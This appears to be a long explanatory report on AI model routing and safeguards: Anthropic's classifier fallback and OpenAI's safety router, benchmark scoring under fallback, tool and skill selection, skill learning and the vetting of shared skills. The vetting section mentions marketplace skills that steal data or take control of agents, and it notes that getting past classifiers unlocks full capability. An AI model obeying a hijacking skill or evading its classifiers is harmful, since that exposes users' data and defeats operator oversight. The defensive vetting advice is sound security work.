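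Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Its explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, the company said, can have a narrower target and cause very few false alarms.

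That is a real advantage, but it depends on hiding the safeguard's use from honest users too. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the idea was bad, the model wasn't capable enough or the safeguard had been triggered. Since users didn't know which answers were in the 0.03%, people doing this kind of work had reason to doubt all of them.

Anthropic made the safeguard visible, but whether it should restrict this work at all remained in dispute. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category. Anthropic has kept it, saying that it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack matching safeguards, and that the classifiers are narrowly targeted and should not affect most AI research.

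### Fallback in later Claude models

Anthropic has since extended fallback to its Opus models and changed where some requests go. The later rows here are based on its help page for Fable and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Building frontier models | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
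| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, for almost all requests | Weakened answer, soon replaced by Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8, for a narrower set | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8, for a narrower set | Opus 5, for dual-use requests | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5, for many dual-use requests | Opus 5 | Blocked |

The safeguards depend on each model's ability. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research, so Opus 5 needs no biology fallback and can serve as the fallback for stronger models. Opus 5.5 is better at biology and has classifiers like Fable's. Opus 5 and 5.5 still scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to write an exploit may go to Opus 4.8.

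The cybersecurity classifier still appears to be the least accurate. Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, but only in biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it says false alarms are rarest.

Scientists' main complaint still stands, because Anthropic does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. Its answer is to check the user instead of the request. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. This helps established laboratories more than students or independent researchers, who may have no organisation to apply through.

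### What a test score means when another model may answer

With fallback, a product can be less capable than the network it is built on. In one test, a model has to turn crashes found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic describes its performance on cybersecurity tasks as "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8.

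The system card gives no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable, so the comparison with Opus is an inference from how reliably the classifiers fire. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Fable therefore did some of the work before Opus would have taken over. In separate tests, where the classifiers blocked Fable and no other model took over, Anthropic found that Fable made no progress.

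A security company buying Fable gets roughly the ability of Opus 4.8 for offensive work, so the Mythos score would mislead it. A government assessing the danger needs the Mythos score, because someone who stole the weights or got past the classifiers completely would have the ability that score measures.

Even the product's score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* puts these results in second and 94th place. Opus therefore supplied the right answer on about 38 of every 100 questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which has few such questions, the same change in scoring lowered Fable's score by only 0.22 points.

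Leaving out the flagged tasks changes the test, so a model's score on the remaining tasks can't be fairly compared with other models' scores on the full set. *Agents' Last Exam* therefore compares the models on the same remaining tasks. On the tasks Fable finished alone, it passed 22.8%, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%.

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made direct measurement of Fable's capabilities impossible. That was true for most outside testers but not for all, since the UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5. The article's other point, that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, holds up better. Mercor's two results for Fable were only weeks apart. A useful report of a score therefore gives the date, the share of tasks that fell back, and whether refusals counted as failures, along with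 the score of the unrestricted network if anyone has measured it. (Testing every path through such a system is a larger job.)

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI began routing for safety earlier and for a different reason. Some ChatGPT models had gone along with users' delusions, and the parents of a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT had sued the company. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The second model is meant to handle the request better, whereas Anthropic's fallback relies on the second model being less capable.

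Testing began on the last weekend of September. In *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, Bellan (2025) describes mixed reactions. Many of the complaints were about secrecy. In the self-published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, lex-au (2025) objected that ordinary prompts were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder noted that the router's scope had grown from acute distress to any "sensitive or emotional topics".

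In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switches models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Naming the model on request is much weaker disclosure than labeling every answer, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. Users also could not turn the routing off, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*.

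By October, OpenAI had also changed where it sent sensitive parts of conversations. OpenAI (2025) wrote that they would now go to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. It had updated GPT-5 Instant with advice from mental health experts and wanted users to get help more quickly.

False alarms are likely to be common in a system like this, because people talk about their feelings far more often than they ask for help with a cyberattack. A message rerouted by mistake may still get a good answer, but someone who chose GPT-4o for its manner gets replies in a different style in the middle of a personal conversation, without being told.

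## Selecting from large collections of tools and skills

The model that receives a request may then have to find the right tool or skill among hundreds or thousands. Public collections grow quickly. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a count of listed skills that rose from 2,179 to 40,285 in 20 days in early 2026. A model that misses the right tool or skill often finishes the job another way, so the user may never notice.

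### How a tool call works

A developer gives the model a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in plain words and a list of arguments, which are the inputs the tool needs. A weather tool might be named "get_weather" and take one argument, the location. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model decides whether to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description. If someone asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes the tool's name and the argument "San Francisco" in a fixed format. The harness then runs the tool and returns the result.

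A model can pick the right tool and still get the arguments wrong. For example, a tool definition may require a due date without showing whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) reports that adding a few sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

Developers once had to write a separate connector for every pairing of an assistant and a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024, gives them a common interface. The harness sends a service a "tools/list" request to get its tool definitions and a "tools/call" request to run a tool. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the call contains the tool name "search" and the query "otters". Since July 2026, each request has carried everything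 the service needs to answer it, so any copy of the service can respond. Services also now return their tools in a fixed order, which lets the harness reuse the model's cached processing of the list. Developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. MCP makes it easy to connect a thousand tools but doesn't specify how the model should choose among them.

### Five ways to choose

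The simplest method is to put every definition in the prompt. Anthropic describes a set-up in which the definitions of 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens, and says it has seen definitions reach 134,000. The model processes them at every step, though caching lowers the price. Skills take less room because, as *The Router Within* (2026) notes, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex preload only each skill's name and description, and the model opens the full text when it needs it. Even so, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills in Liu and colleagues' experiments raised the average run from 485,000 input tokens to 1.95 million. With a long list, the model also confuses tools with similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, says accuracy starts to fall beyond 30 to 50 tools.

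With search, the prompt starts with only a search tool and perhaps the three to five tools that the model uses most. To find another tool, the model writes a query. The search software compares the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of up to 10,000 tools and adds the full definitions of the best matches, five by default, to the conversation. In Anthropic's example, this reduced the prompt from 77,000 tokens to 8,700. GitHub's *Tool search* describes the same method for its coding assistant. Each search adds a round trip, and Anthropic notes that the model has to search again if the harness has compressed the part of the conversation where it found the tool.

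A keyword search finds nothing when the query and the definition use different words. A search that compares meanings returns its best match even when nothing fits, unless it has a threshold like the one Srun and colleagues gave their router.

A menu splits the choice into two steps, first a category and then an item. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested this with up to 120 artificial skills in groups of three near-synonyms. In the larger libraries, menus raised accuracy from about 45% to about 84% for GPT-4o-mini and from 63% to 72% for GPT-4o, both models from 2024. The categories matched the groups exactly, which real collections seldom allow. If an item could belong in two categories, the model may open the wrong category and never see the item. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, used reinforcement learning to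 train a small model to choose from the top level of such a menu. The model still worked without retraining when they enlarged the menu from 8 detailed skills to 24, though that is still a small collection.

Another option is to train a separate selector that ranks the collection before the main model starts. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model to shortlist 20 skills from about 80,000 and another to rank the shortlist. The two models took about half a second and put a needed skill first on 74.0% of tasks, compared with 68.0% for an off-the-shelf pair with 13 times as many parameters. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) also found that off-the-shelf search models performed poorly on large skill libraries and that training helped.

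The selector did much worse on tasks that needed several skills. It got all of them into its top ten only 35% of the time, slightly less often than the larger untrained pair. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) adds that skills which are each relevant to a request may not work together, so it trains its selector on rejected choices as well as accepted ones. *The Router Within* uses no separate selector. It uses two small trained matrices to shortlist skills based on the main model's internal numbers, then has the same model examine the top candidates in full.

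The fifth method, from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, presents each tool as a file of code. The model browses the folders, opens the files it needs and writes a program that calls the tools. In Anthropic's example, this cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Search reduces the tokens used for tool definitions by about as much, but code also reduces those used for results. Suppose a manager asks who in a team of 20 went over their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense lines pass through the model. A program can add them up and return only two or three names. On complex research tasks, calling tools from code reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297.

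Code needs a secure place to run, with resource limits and monitoring. The expense lines also aren't in the model's context, so it probably won't detect if some of them are in a different currency.

### An example with 500 tools

Suppose a company connects 500 tools with definitions of 200 tokens each. Putting every definition in the prompt uses 100,000 tokens, while searching for the best five tools and loading only their definitions uses about 1,000. The menu in this table has 25 categories of 20 tools, with a 20-token label for each category.

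| Method | Tokens of definitions in the main prompt | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the prompt | 100,000 | The model picks a similar tool, or none |
| Search | About 1,000 per search | The query doesn't match the right tool |
| Menu | About 4,500 | The model opens the wrong category |
| Trained selector | About 1,000, plus the selector's own computing | The shortlist lacks one of several tools the task needs |
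| Code | About 1,000 for five files, plus the folder listing | The program mishandles data the model never sees |

Suppose also that search finds the right tool 92% of the time, and that a task involves ten such choices. If the misses are independent, the chance that the model has every tool it needs is

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

A retry could improve this a lot. If the model noticed every miss and a second search had an independent 92% chance of success, each choice would succeed 99.4% of the time and all ten would succeed 94% of the time. The gain may be smaller, because a description that lacks the right words for one query may well lack them for the next. With 10,000 irrelevant skills installed, Liu and colleagues compared a single search per task with several differently worded ones. The extra searches raised the share of tasks with every needed skill among the candidates from 78.0% to 86.2%, fixing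 about 37% of the failures. If a retry fixed the same share of misses in the 500-tool example, all ten choices would succeed about 60% of the time.

The model also has to realise that it should retry. This is obvious when a search returns nothing, but not when it returns five plausible wrong tools. A developer can help by listing the available kinds of tool in the prompt, so that the model knows there is something to look for.

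### What happens as the collection grows

Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini libraries of 5 to 200 artificial skills and asked them only to name the right one. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% with 200. Li fitted the results with

accuracy ≈ α ÷ (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library and κ is the size at which accuracy has halved. κ came out at about 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. The exponent γ, which was 1.72 for one model and 1.56 for the other, sets how steeply accuracy falls.

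This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of library size, because the skills came from 40 categories of five, and larger libraries contain more skills from the same category. A skill in a random library of 20 competes with an average of 0.4 others from its category, compared with four in the library of 200.

Li's second experiment separates the two effects better. Both models chose correctly every time from 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower when the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones. Adding instructions of 30, 100 or 300 tokens to each skill gave about the same results.

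Skills that fit the topic but do the wrong job seem to harm search software less in a very large collection. Zheng and colleagues added 780 such skills, which made their collection only 1% larger. Their trained selector's score fell from 76% to 72% and keyword search fell from 35% to 28%, while the large untrained pair stayed at 68%. There were only 75 tasks, so the selector's drop amounts to three tasks.

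Unrelated items cause a different problem by making agents less likely to open any skill. Liu and colleagues gave agents real tasks together with the skills they needed and up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. The agents opened 73.6% of the needed skills when no irrelevant ones were added and 27.4% when 1,000 were added. They rarely opened a wrong skill instead, but the share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%.

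To test whether the number of entries alone caused the drop, the researchers took ten tasks and replaced the text of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. The agents opened 73.5% of the needed skills with nothing added, 63.9% with 1,000 placeholders, and 18.6% with 1,000 readable entries. On these tasks, the number and length of the entries therefore account for about 10 points of the loss, and readable descriptions account for the other 45.

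When Liu and colleagues showed the models the same 1,000 extra skills but asked them only to select, the models still picked 73.9% of the needed ones. They did much worse when they had to select skills and do the task in the same run. Telling them to plan their use of skills first helped only partly. In one run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills, but it loaded one and failed the task.

Choosing skills in a separate step beforehand works better. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the agents solved 38.6% of tasks within three attempts. When a first call to the model picked up to five skills and the agent saw only those, they solved 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills. The selection call used 36,000 input tokens, but total use per run fell from almost 2 million tokens to 547,000. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, the full list was too long for the selection call. Agents then solved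 50.4% of tasks when a model chose from the results of several search queries, against 41.5% with a single search. The drawback is that the agent can't see an unselected skill if it turns out to need one halfway through.

Newer models may cope better with long lists of tools. On Anthropic's internal MCP tests, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tools, so these results don't show how many it takes for either model to start failing. A model's success rate can also hide its failure to open the skills it needs. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, while its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. Operators should therefore log which tools and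 skills the model opens as well as whether it finishes the task.

### The author's influence on the choice

When a model or a search program selects skills by description, how the description is written affects the result. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, the median description had 21 words and the median skill had 704, so most descriptions left out a lot. Hiding the full text from the large untrained pair reduced its score from 68% to 24%. The researchers then had a language model write a better description of each right skill from its full text, without changing the skills themselves or the descriptions of competing skills. Three selectors had put a needed skill first 24–27% of the time, and with the new descriptions they did so 53–61% of the time.

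Those new descriptions were honest summaries, but a dishonest author can use the same method. Anthropic advises developers to include keywords that match how users describe their tasks. This helps a developer whose tool is hard to find, and it equally helps a vendor who wants its payment tool chosen over a better one. A selector that reads a tool's full text is harder to mislead with a short description, but the same author usually writes the full text too.

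Whoever curates the collection should therefore check each description against what the item does, and again whenever the author changes it. Similar items should be merged or given descriptions that state how they differ. Two services may both offer a tool called "search", because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls for tool names to be unique only within one service. Adding the service's name as a prefix avoids this clash. Under the MCP specification, an application must also treat a service's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless it trusts the service.

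A tool or skill can do harm even when the model doesn't choose it, because its description may distract the model from the others. Before adding one, a curator can run a fixed set of typical requests with and without it and compare which items the model opens. If the model opens the new item for requests where it used to open an older one, the curator has to check whether the new item does those jobs better or just has a more appealing description.

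## Writing, learning and checking skills

A good description gets a skill opened, but the skill's instructions and files determine whether it helps. Anthropic introduced a format for such instructions and files, called Agent Skills, in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Willison listed GitHub and the coding tool Cursor among the early adopters, and OpenAI's Codex adopted the format within two days.

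### What a skill contains

A skill in this format is a folder. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the folder must contain a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description and continues with instructions. It may also contain other documents, templates and scripts. The model reads this material in stages. One of the skills that Claude uses to edit documents deals with PDF files:

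| Level | Contents of the PDF skill | When Claude reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name and description | At the start of every session |
| 2 | The instructions in SKILL.md | When a request involves a PDF |
| 3 | forms.md, on filling in forms | When the PDF is a form to fill in |
| 3 | reference.md, with further detail | When the instructions aren't enough |
| 3 | A Python script that lists a form's fields | Claude can run it without reading it |

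Suppose a user asks Claude to fill in a PDF form. At first the context window holds the request and the descriptions of all the installed skills. Claude sees that the PDF skill applies and opens SKILL.md. Its instructions refer to forms.md, so Claude opens that too and leaves reference.md closed. It then runs the script, which returns a list of the form's fields. Neither the code nor the PDF has to enter the context window, and the script works the same way every time.

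Most skills are short. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured about 767,000 public skills and found that the median SKILL.md has about 1,200 tokens.

Writing a skill requires no programming, and Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* reports that product managers and analysts already write them. By spring 2026, Li and colleagues had counted about two million public skills, though they counted a skill more than once if several types of source listed it.

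### How systems learn skills

An agent can also write skills from its own experience. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an early agent of this kind, which used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. One call to GPT-4 proposed a task, such as making a stone shovel, and another wrote a program to do it. The agent ran the program in the game and reported any errors to GPT-4. A further call judged whether the task had succeeded, a step the researchers called self-verification. If it had, the agent added the program to its library, where later programs could call it. If not, GPT-4 revised the program, and after four rounds without success the agent moved on to another task.

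Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. Removing self-verification cut the number of items by 73%. Choosing tasks at random cut it by 93%, because some tasks came up before the agent was ready for them. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later rounds. The library's benefit was clearer in a new world, where Voyager completed four unfamiliar tasks in an average of 18 to 21 rounds each. Without the library, it took 26 to 36 rounds and failed one of 12 attempts.

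Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, used a stricter test for agents that work on websites. Once a model judges that the agent has completed a task, their method, Agent Skill Induction, turns parts of the recorded clicks into short Python functions, such as one that searches for a product. It then removes any recorded steps after the last function and replays the task with the functions in place of the clicks, leaving the agent to finish the task itself. Without this removal, a recorded final answer would be right even if the function didn't work. A function enters the library only if the task succeeds again, the agent uses the function, and every call to a new function changes something on the page.

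New functions passed this test in only 15.6% of turns. An earlier method, which stored skills as untested text, added them about twice as often. On the 812 tasks of the benchmark WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 32.7% with no skills, 36.3% with untested text and 40.4% with tested functions. An ablation on the benchmark's shopping site suggests that testing mattered more than the use of code. Untested text scored 32.6% there, the same skills tested and written out as text would be expected to land in between, and tested text in fact scored 39.0%, close to the 40.1% for functions. (The paper's main results give 34.8% for untested text on that site, which narrows the gap but doesn't change the order.)

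A function can also stop working when the website changes. One that sorted products through a drop-down menu failed on another shop's site, which used a sidebar. The agents mostly noticed this and avoided the function, and they could write a replacement.

*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model and expands its skill library together. After each round of validation, the system identifies task categories with a success rate below 40%. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, reads failed attempts in those categories and writes new skills, which go straight into the library. The library grew from 55 skills to 100 during training. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 84.4% when the library stayed fixed.

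Skills probably account for less of the agent's 12.3-point lead over ordinary reinforcement learning than Xia and colleagues claim. Their model first learned from o3's demonstrations, and without that step it scored 65.2%, below the 77.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, a 2026 survey, points out more generally that when the model and the skills change together, a higher score doesn't show which of them improved.

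The strongest systems of late 2026 leave the model unchanged and test each change to the library more carefully. *EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang et al., 2026) keeps one general skill for all tasks and adds specialised skills for groups of related tasks. When the agent fails, a stronger model compares the failed run with a successful one to find the cause. The system then writes a specialised skill if none covers the group, edits a skill that misled the agent or left out a step, or changes the selection rule if the agent received the wrong skill. It makes no change if the agent took the right steps and still failed.

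The system then compares each new or edited specialised skill with the old library by running the same tasks several times with each. Suppose ten tasks, run three times each, produce 15 successes with the old library and 19 with the new skill, a gain of 4. If the old library usually produces 18 successes on these tasks, 15 was an unusually low result, and the real gain is closer to 1. The system therefore requires a large enough gain over both the current result and the usual one. It also requires the gain to appear in enough of the repetitions and limits how many tasks may go from succeeding in every run to failing in every run. Finally, it repeats the comparison on separate validation tasks.

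Across five benchmarks, EvoMoSkill raised the average scores of five models by 14.9 to 23.8 percentage points compared with using no skills. Removing the limit on newly failing tasks lowered scores in all nine settings tested, by 6.4 points on average. The system retires a specialised skill if its results keep declining on a fixed set of tasks, but keeps the skill's text as a draft.

An edit can also break something that only older tasks depend on. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, guard against this by giving each skill a lasting set of tests, as programmers do with code. A model writes about eight tests per skill from records of past runs. Some check the answer, some check the steps, and some check that earlier mistakes don't recur. In one example, an edit improves how a skill ranks search results but drops a step that removes duplicates. The answers are still right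 when the search returns no duplicates, so testing only the answers can miss the mistake.

Yi and colleagues added these tests to four existing learning systems and tried the systems on three benchmarks. Average accuracy on old tasks rose from 42.6% to 52.4%, but accuracy on new tasks fell from 55.1% to 54.1%. The tests have to stay fixed while the system repairs a failed edit. With fixed tests, 9% of the repaired versions that passed made old tasks worse, compared with 24% when the system wrote tests to suit each new version.

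Tests that are kept over time can also preserve old mistakes. When Yi and colleagues planted wrong answers in the records of 60 skills, the tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. Retiring any test that contradicted a known right answer reduced that share to 8%.

| System | What triggers a new skill | What admits it | What happens to old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | A new task in the game | GPT-4 judges that the program did the task | They stay, and new skills build on them |
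| Agent Skill Induction | A web task that a model judges successful | The agent repeats the task with the skill | The agent can rewrite them for a new site |
| SkillRL | A success rate below 40% in a category | No separate test | The stronger model suggests revisions |
| EvoMoSkill | Failures in a group with no specialised skill | Repeated comparisons with the old library | Edits face similar checks, and declining skills retire |
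| Self-Regression-Test | The learning system it is attached to decides | New skills enter untested and get tests later | A merged skill must pass both sets of tests; after a deletion, the remaining library must pass the deleted skill's tests |

Other systems use simpler rules. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods. One saves an edit only if the average score rises, and another saves its library whenever the result is valid, not empty and different from before. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) deletes a skill after five rounds without use and merges a new skill into an old one if their similarity score is at least 0.8. *Selm* (2026) raises or lowers the confidence assigned to each skill and can delete skills.

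Deleting unused skills is risky in a business, because a skill for closing the annual accounts could be deleted long before anyone needs it again. Agents also often fail to open skills they need, so lack of use doesn't show that a skill is useless. *Skill-V* (2026) takes the better approach of treating each stored skill as a claim that new experience can disprove, and revising the skill when that happens.

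### Whether skills help

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how much skills help. Its 87 tasks include detecting network intrusions, analysing company filings and modelling water flow, and most would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with skills written by people and an automatic test of the result. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each task, with and without the skills.

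The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points. It was smallest in mathematics, at 9.7 points, probably because models already know more of the usual procedures there.

On three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills before starting each task. This did more harm than good:

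| Harness and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, and sometimes it followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task.

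Even the human-written skills lowered performance on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed a much heavier procedure than the task needed or replaced a better method the model would have used without them. Others directed the agent to software it couldn't debug. The most comprehensive skills added 0.7 points on average, while compact and standard-length ones added about 20.

Results from the benchmark's first release showed a similar pattern but different figures. *SoK* (2026) reports that skills made 16 of 84 tasks worse, one of them by 39.3 points, and that self-written skills lowered the average by only 1.3 points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that tasks and skills changed between versions, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

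The average gain on SkillsBench probably overstates what a typical user would get. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and supplied suitable skills for every remaining task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the tasks under more realistic conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and when the right skills were mixed with irrelevant ones.

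*EconSkills* (2026) found a smaller benefit on live websites with economic data. Giving the agent one matching skill raised its success rate from 41.0% to 49.3% over 300 runs, turning 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures. Some of these changes are luck, since an agent can succeed on one try and fail on the next, but a small average gain can hide many individual losses.

Feng and colleagues' results help explain why self-written skills did so badly. They had GPT-5.6-Sol write one skill for each of five benchmarks without testing or revising it. Across five models, these skills helped in 9 of 25 comparisons, hurt performance in 11 and made no difference in 5. The skills that EvoMoSkill tested and revised, also with GPT-5.6-Sol, helped in all 25. A model can therefore write useful skills if it has similar tasks to practise on and a reliable way to score the results, which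 the agents in SkillsBench did not have.

### Accepting a skill from someone else

A shared skill can be dangerous as well as unhelpful. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after the format appeared. According to the summary in *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. Many of these vulnerabilities could be honest mistakes, but a follow-up study of the behaviour of 98,380 skills confirmed two kinds of deliberate attack, one that steals data and one that takes control of the agent.

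An organisation can protect itself with a fixed procedure for accepting skills:

1. Read every file. Anthropic advises particular attention to bundled scripts and images, to other code that the skill depends on, and to anything that connects to an outside network.

2. Scan the files automatically, and use the results to decide where to look harder. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the share of skills flagged as suspicious was 46.8% on one marketplace, 23% on another and 6% on a third. Rates this high mean either a great many malicious skills or a great many false alarms, so a scan can't settle the matter by itself.

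3. Run the skill in isolation, with copies of files, no real passwords and no network access beyond what it needs. The format has an experimental field for listing allowed tools, but Willison notes that support for it may vary between products. The skill's author also fills it in, so the harness has to enforce the limits.

4. Run the same tasks with and without the skill, using the same model and harness, and count losses as well as gains. Small tests prove little. In *EconSkills*, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 46 to 21 about three times in 1,000. A split of 5 to 2 looks similar, but chance would produce one at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

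5. Fix the version, including the versions of any software the skill uses. A skill that fetches instructions from a website can change without any change to its files, so the reviewer should copy those instructions into the folder or reject the skill.

6. Sign the approved files with a cryptographic key, and set the harness to refuse any skill whose files don't match the signature. This detects later tampering. It doesn't show that the reviewer was right to approve the skill.

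7. Repeat the tests when the model, the harness or a related skill changes.

The last step is easy to skip when the skill itself hasn't changed, but *Skill Transfer* (2026) shows why it matters. A skill written for GPT-5.4 lowered the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's score on spreadsheet tasks from 48.0% to 39.5%, apparently because the skill left out steps that the stronger model took without instructions. In the other direction, *WikiSkill* (2026) found that skills developed with a small model contained workarounds, such as single-line commands, that kept a stronger model from writing complete scripts.

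Moving a skill to another model often works well, though. Feng and colleagues tried 18 such transfers, and all of them beat using no skill. In *Skill Transfer*, GPT-5.4 even did better with a version rewritten for GPT-5.4-mini than with the original, scoring 81.3% instead of 67.5%. A change of model is therefore a reason to test a skill again, but not necessarily to rewrite it. (Some systems choose the model and the skill together, as Wu and colleagues do in MAESTRO.)

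Testing skills in isolation is least reliable for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment. Yi and colleagues scored their tests on how well they caught harmful edits without blocking harmless ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The tests scored 0.90 in the main audit but only 0.61 for irreversible actions. They also caught 71% of problems between skills in the easier cases but 52% when five skills changed together. Operators should therefore require human approval before irreversible actions, even if the skill has passed every test.

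### What a reader can and can't predict

Skills are, in an important sense, easier to inspect than a model's weights. A typical SKILL.md takes a few minutes to read, whereas one of K3's experts has 33 million weights, and nobody can read an instruction in them. A reviewer can find a line in a skill that sends files to an unknown address, delete it and compare the two versions. Removing the whole skill removes all its instructions, although the model may still be able to do the same thing without them.

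But reading an instruction doesn't reliably show what effect it will have. Yi and colleagues asked 18 graduate students in software engineering to judge skill updates from an audit in which half the updates were harmful. Students who saw only the changed text were right 54.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Those who also saw the skill's tests were right 84.6% of the time and took about a third less time.

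A skill's text only partly determines the agent's behaviour. If a skill says to "clear out old files", one model might move them to an archive and another might delete them. The same model might do either, depending on the rest of the conversation. It might also ignore the instruction. Li and colleagues saw some agents acknowledge a skill and then carry on without using it.

A script is more predictable than written instructions because the same code does the same thing with the same inputs, but the model still chooses when to run it and what inputs to use. If an agent must never delete a customer's files, the operator should block deletion in the harness's permissions, so that the rule doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction.

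## Combining several answers into one

An agent that fails a task may succeed on a second try with the same model, tools and skills. Ensembles usually combine the results of several such tries in one of four ways.

Majority voting is the simplest method. A program puts a question to one model several times, or to several models, and returns the most common final answer. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

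Selection by a verifier, often called best-of-n, also works for answers that rarely match each other, such as computer programs. The system collects n candidates, runs tests or some other check on each, and keeps the one that does best.

Merging uses another model to write a new answer from the existing ones. The best-known version is Mixture-of-Agents, which is unrelated to the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) introduced the design, in which several models answer separately and each model in the next layer reads all of those answers before writing its own. A final model, the aggregator, writes the answer that the user sees.

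In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the other agents' answers and revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the agents' final answers usually go to a vote.

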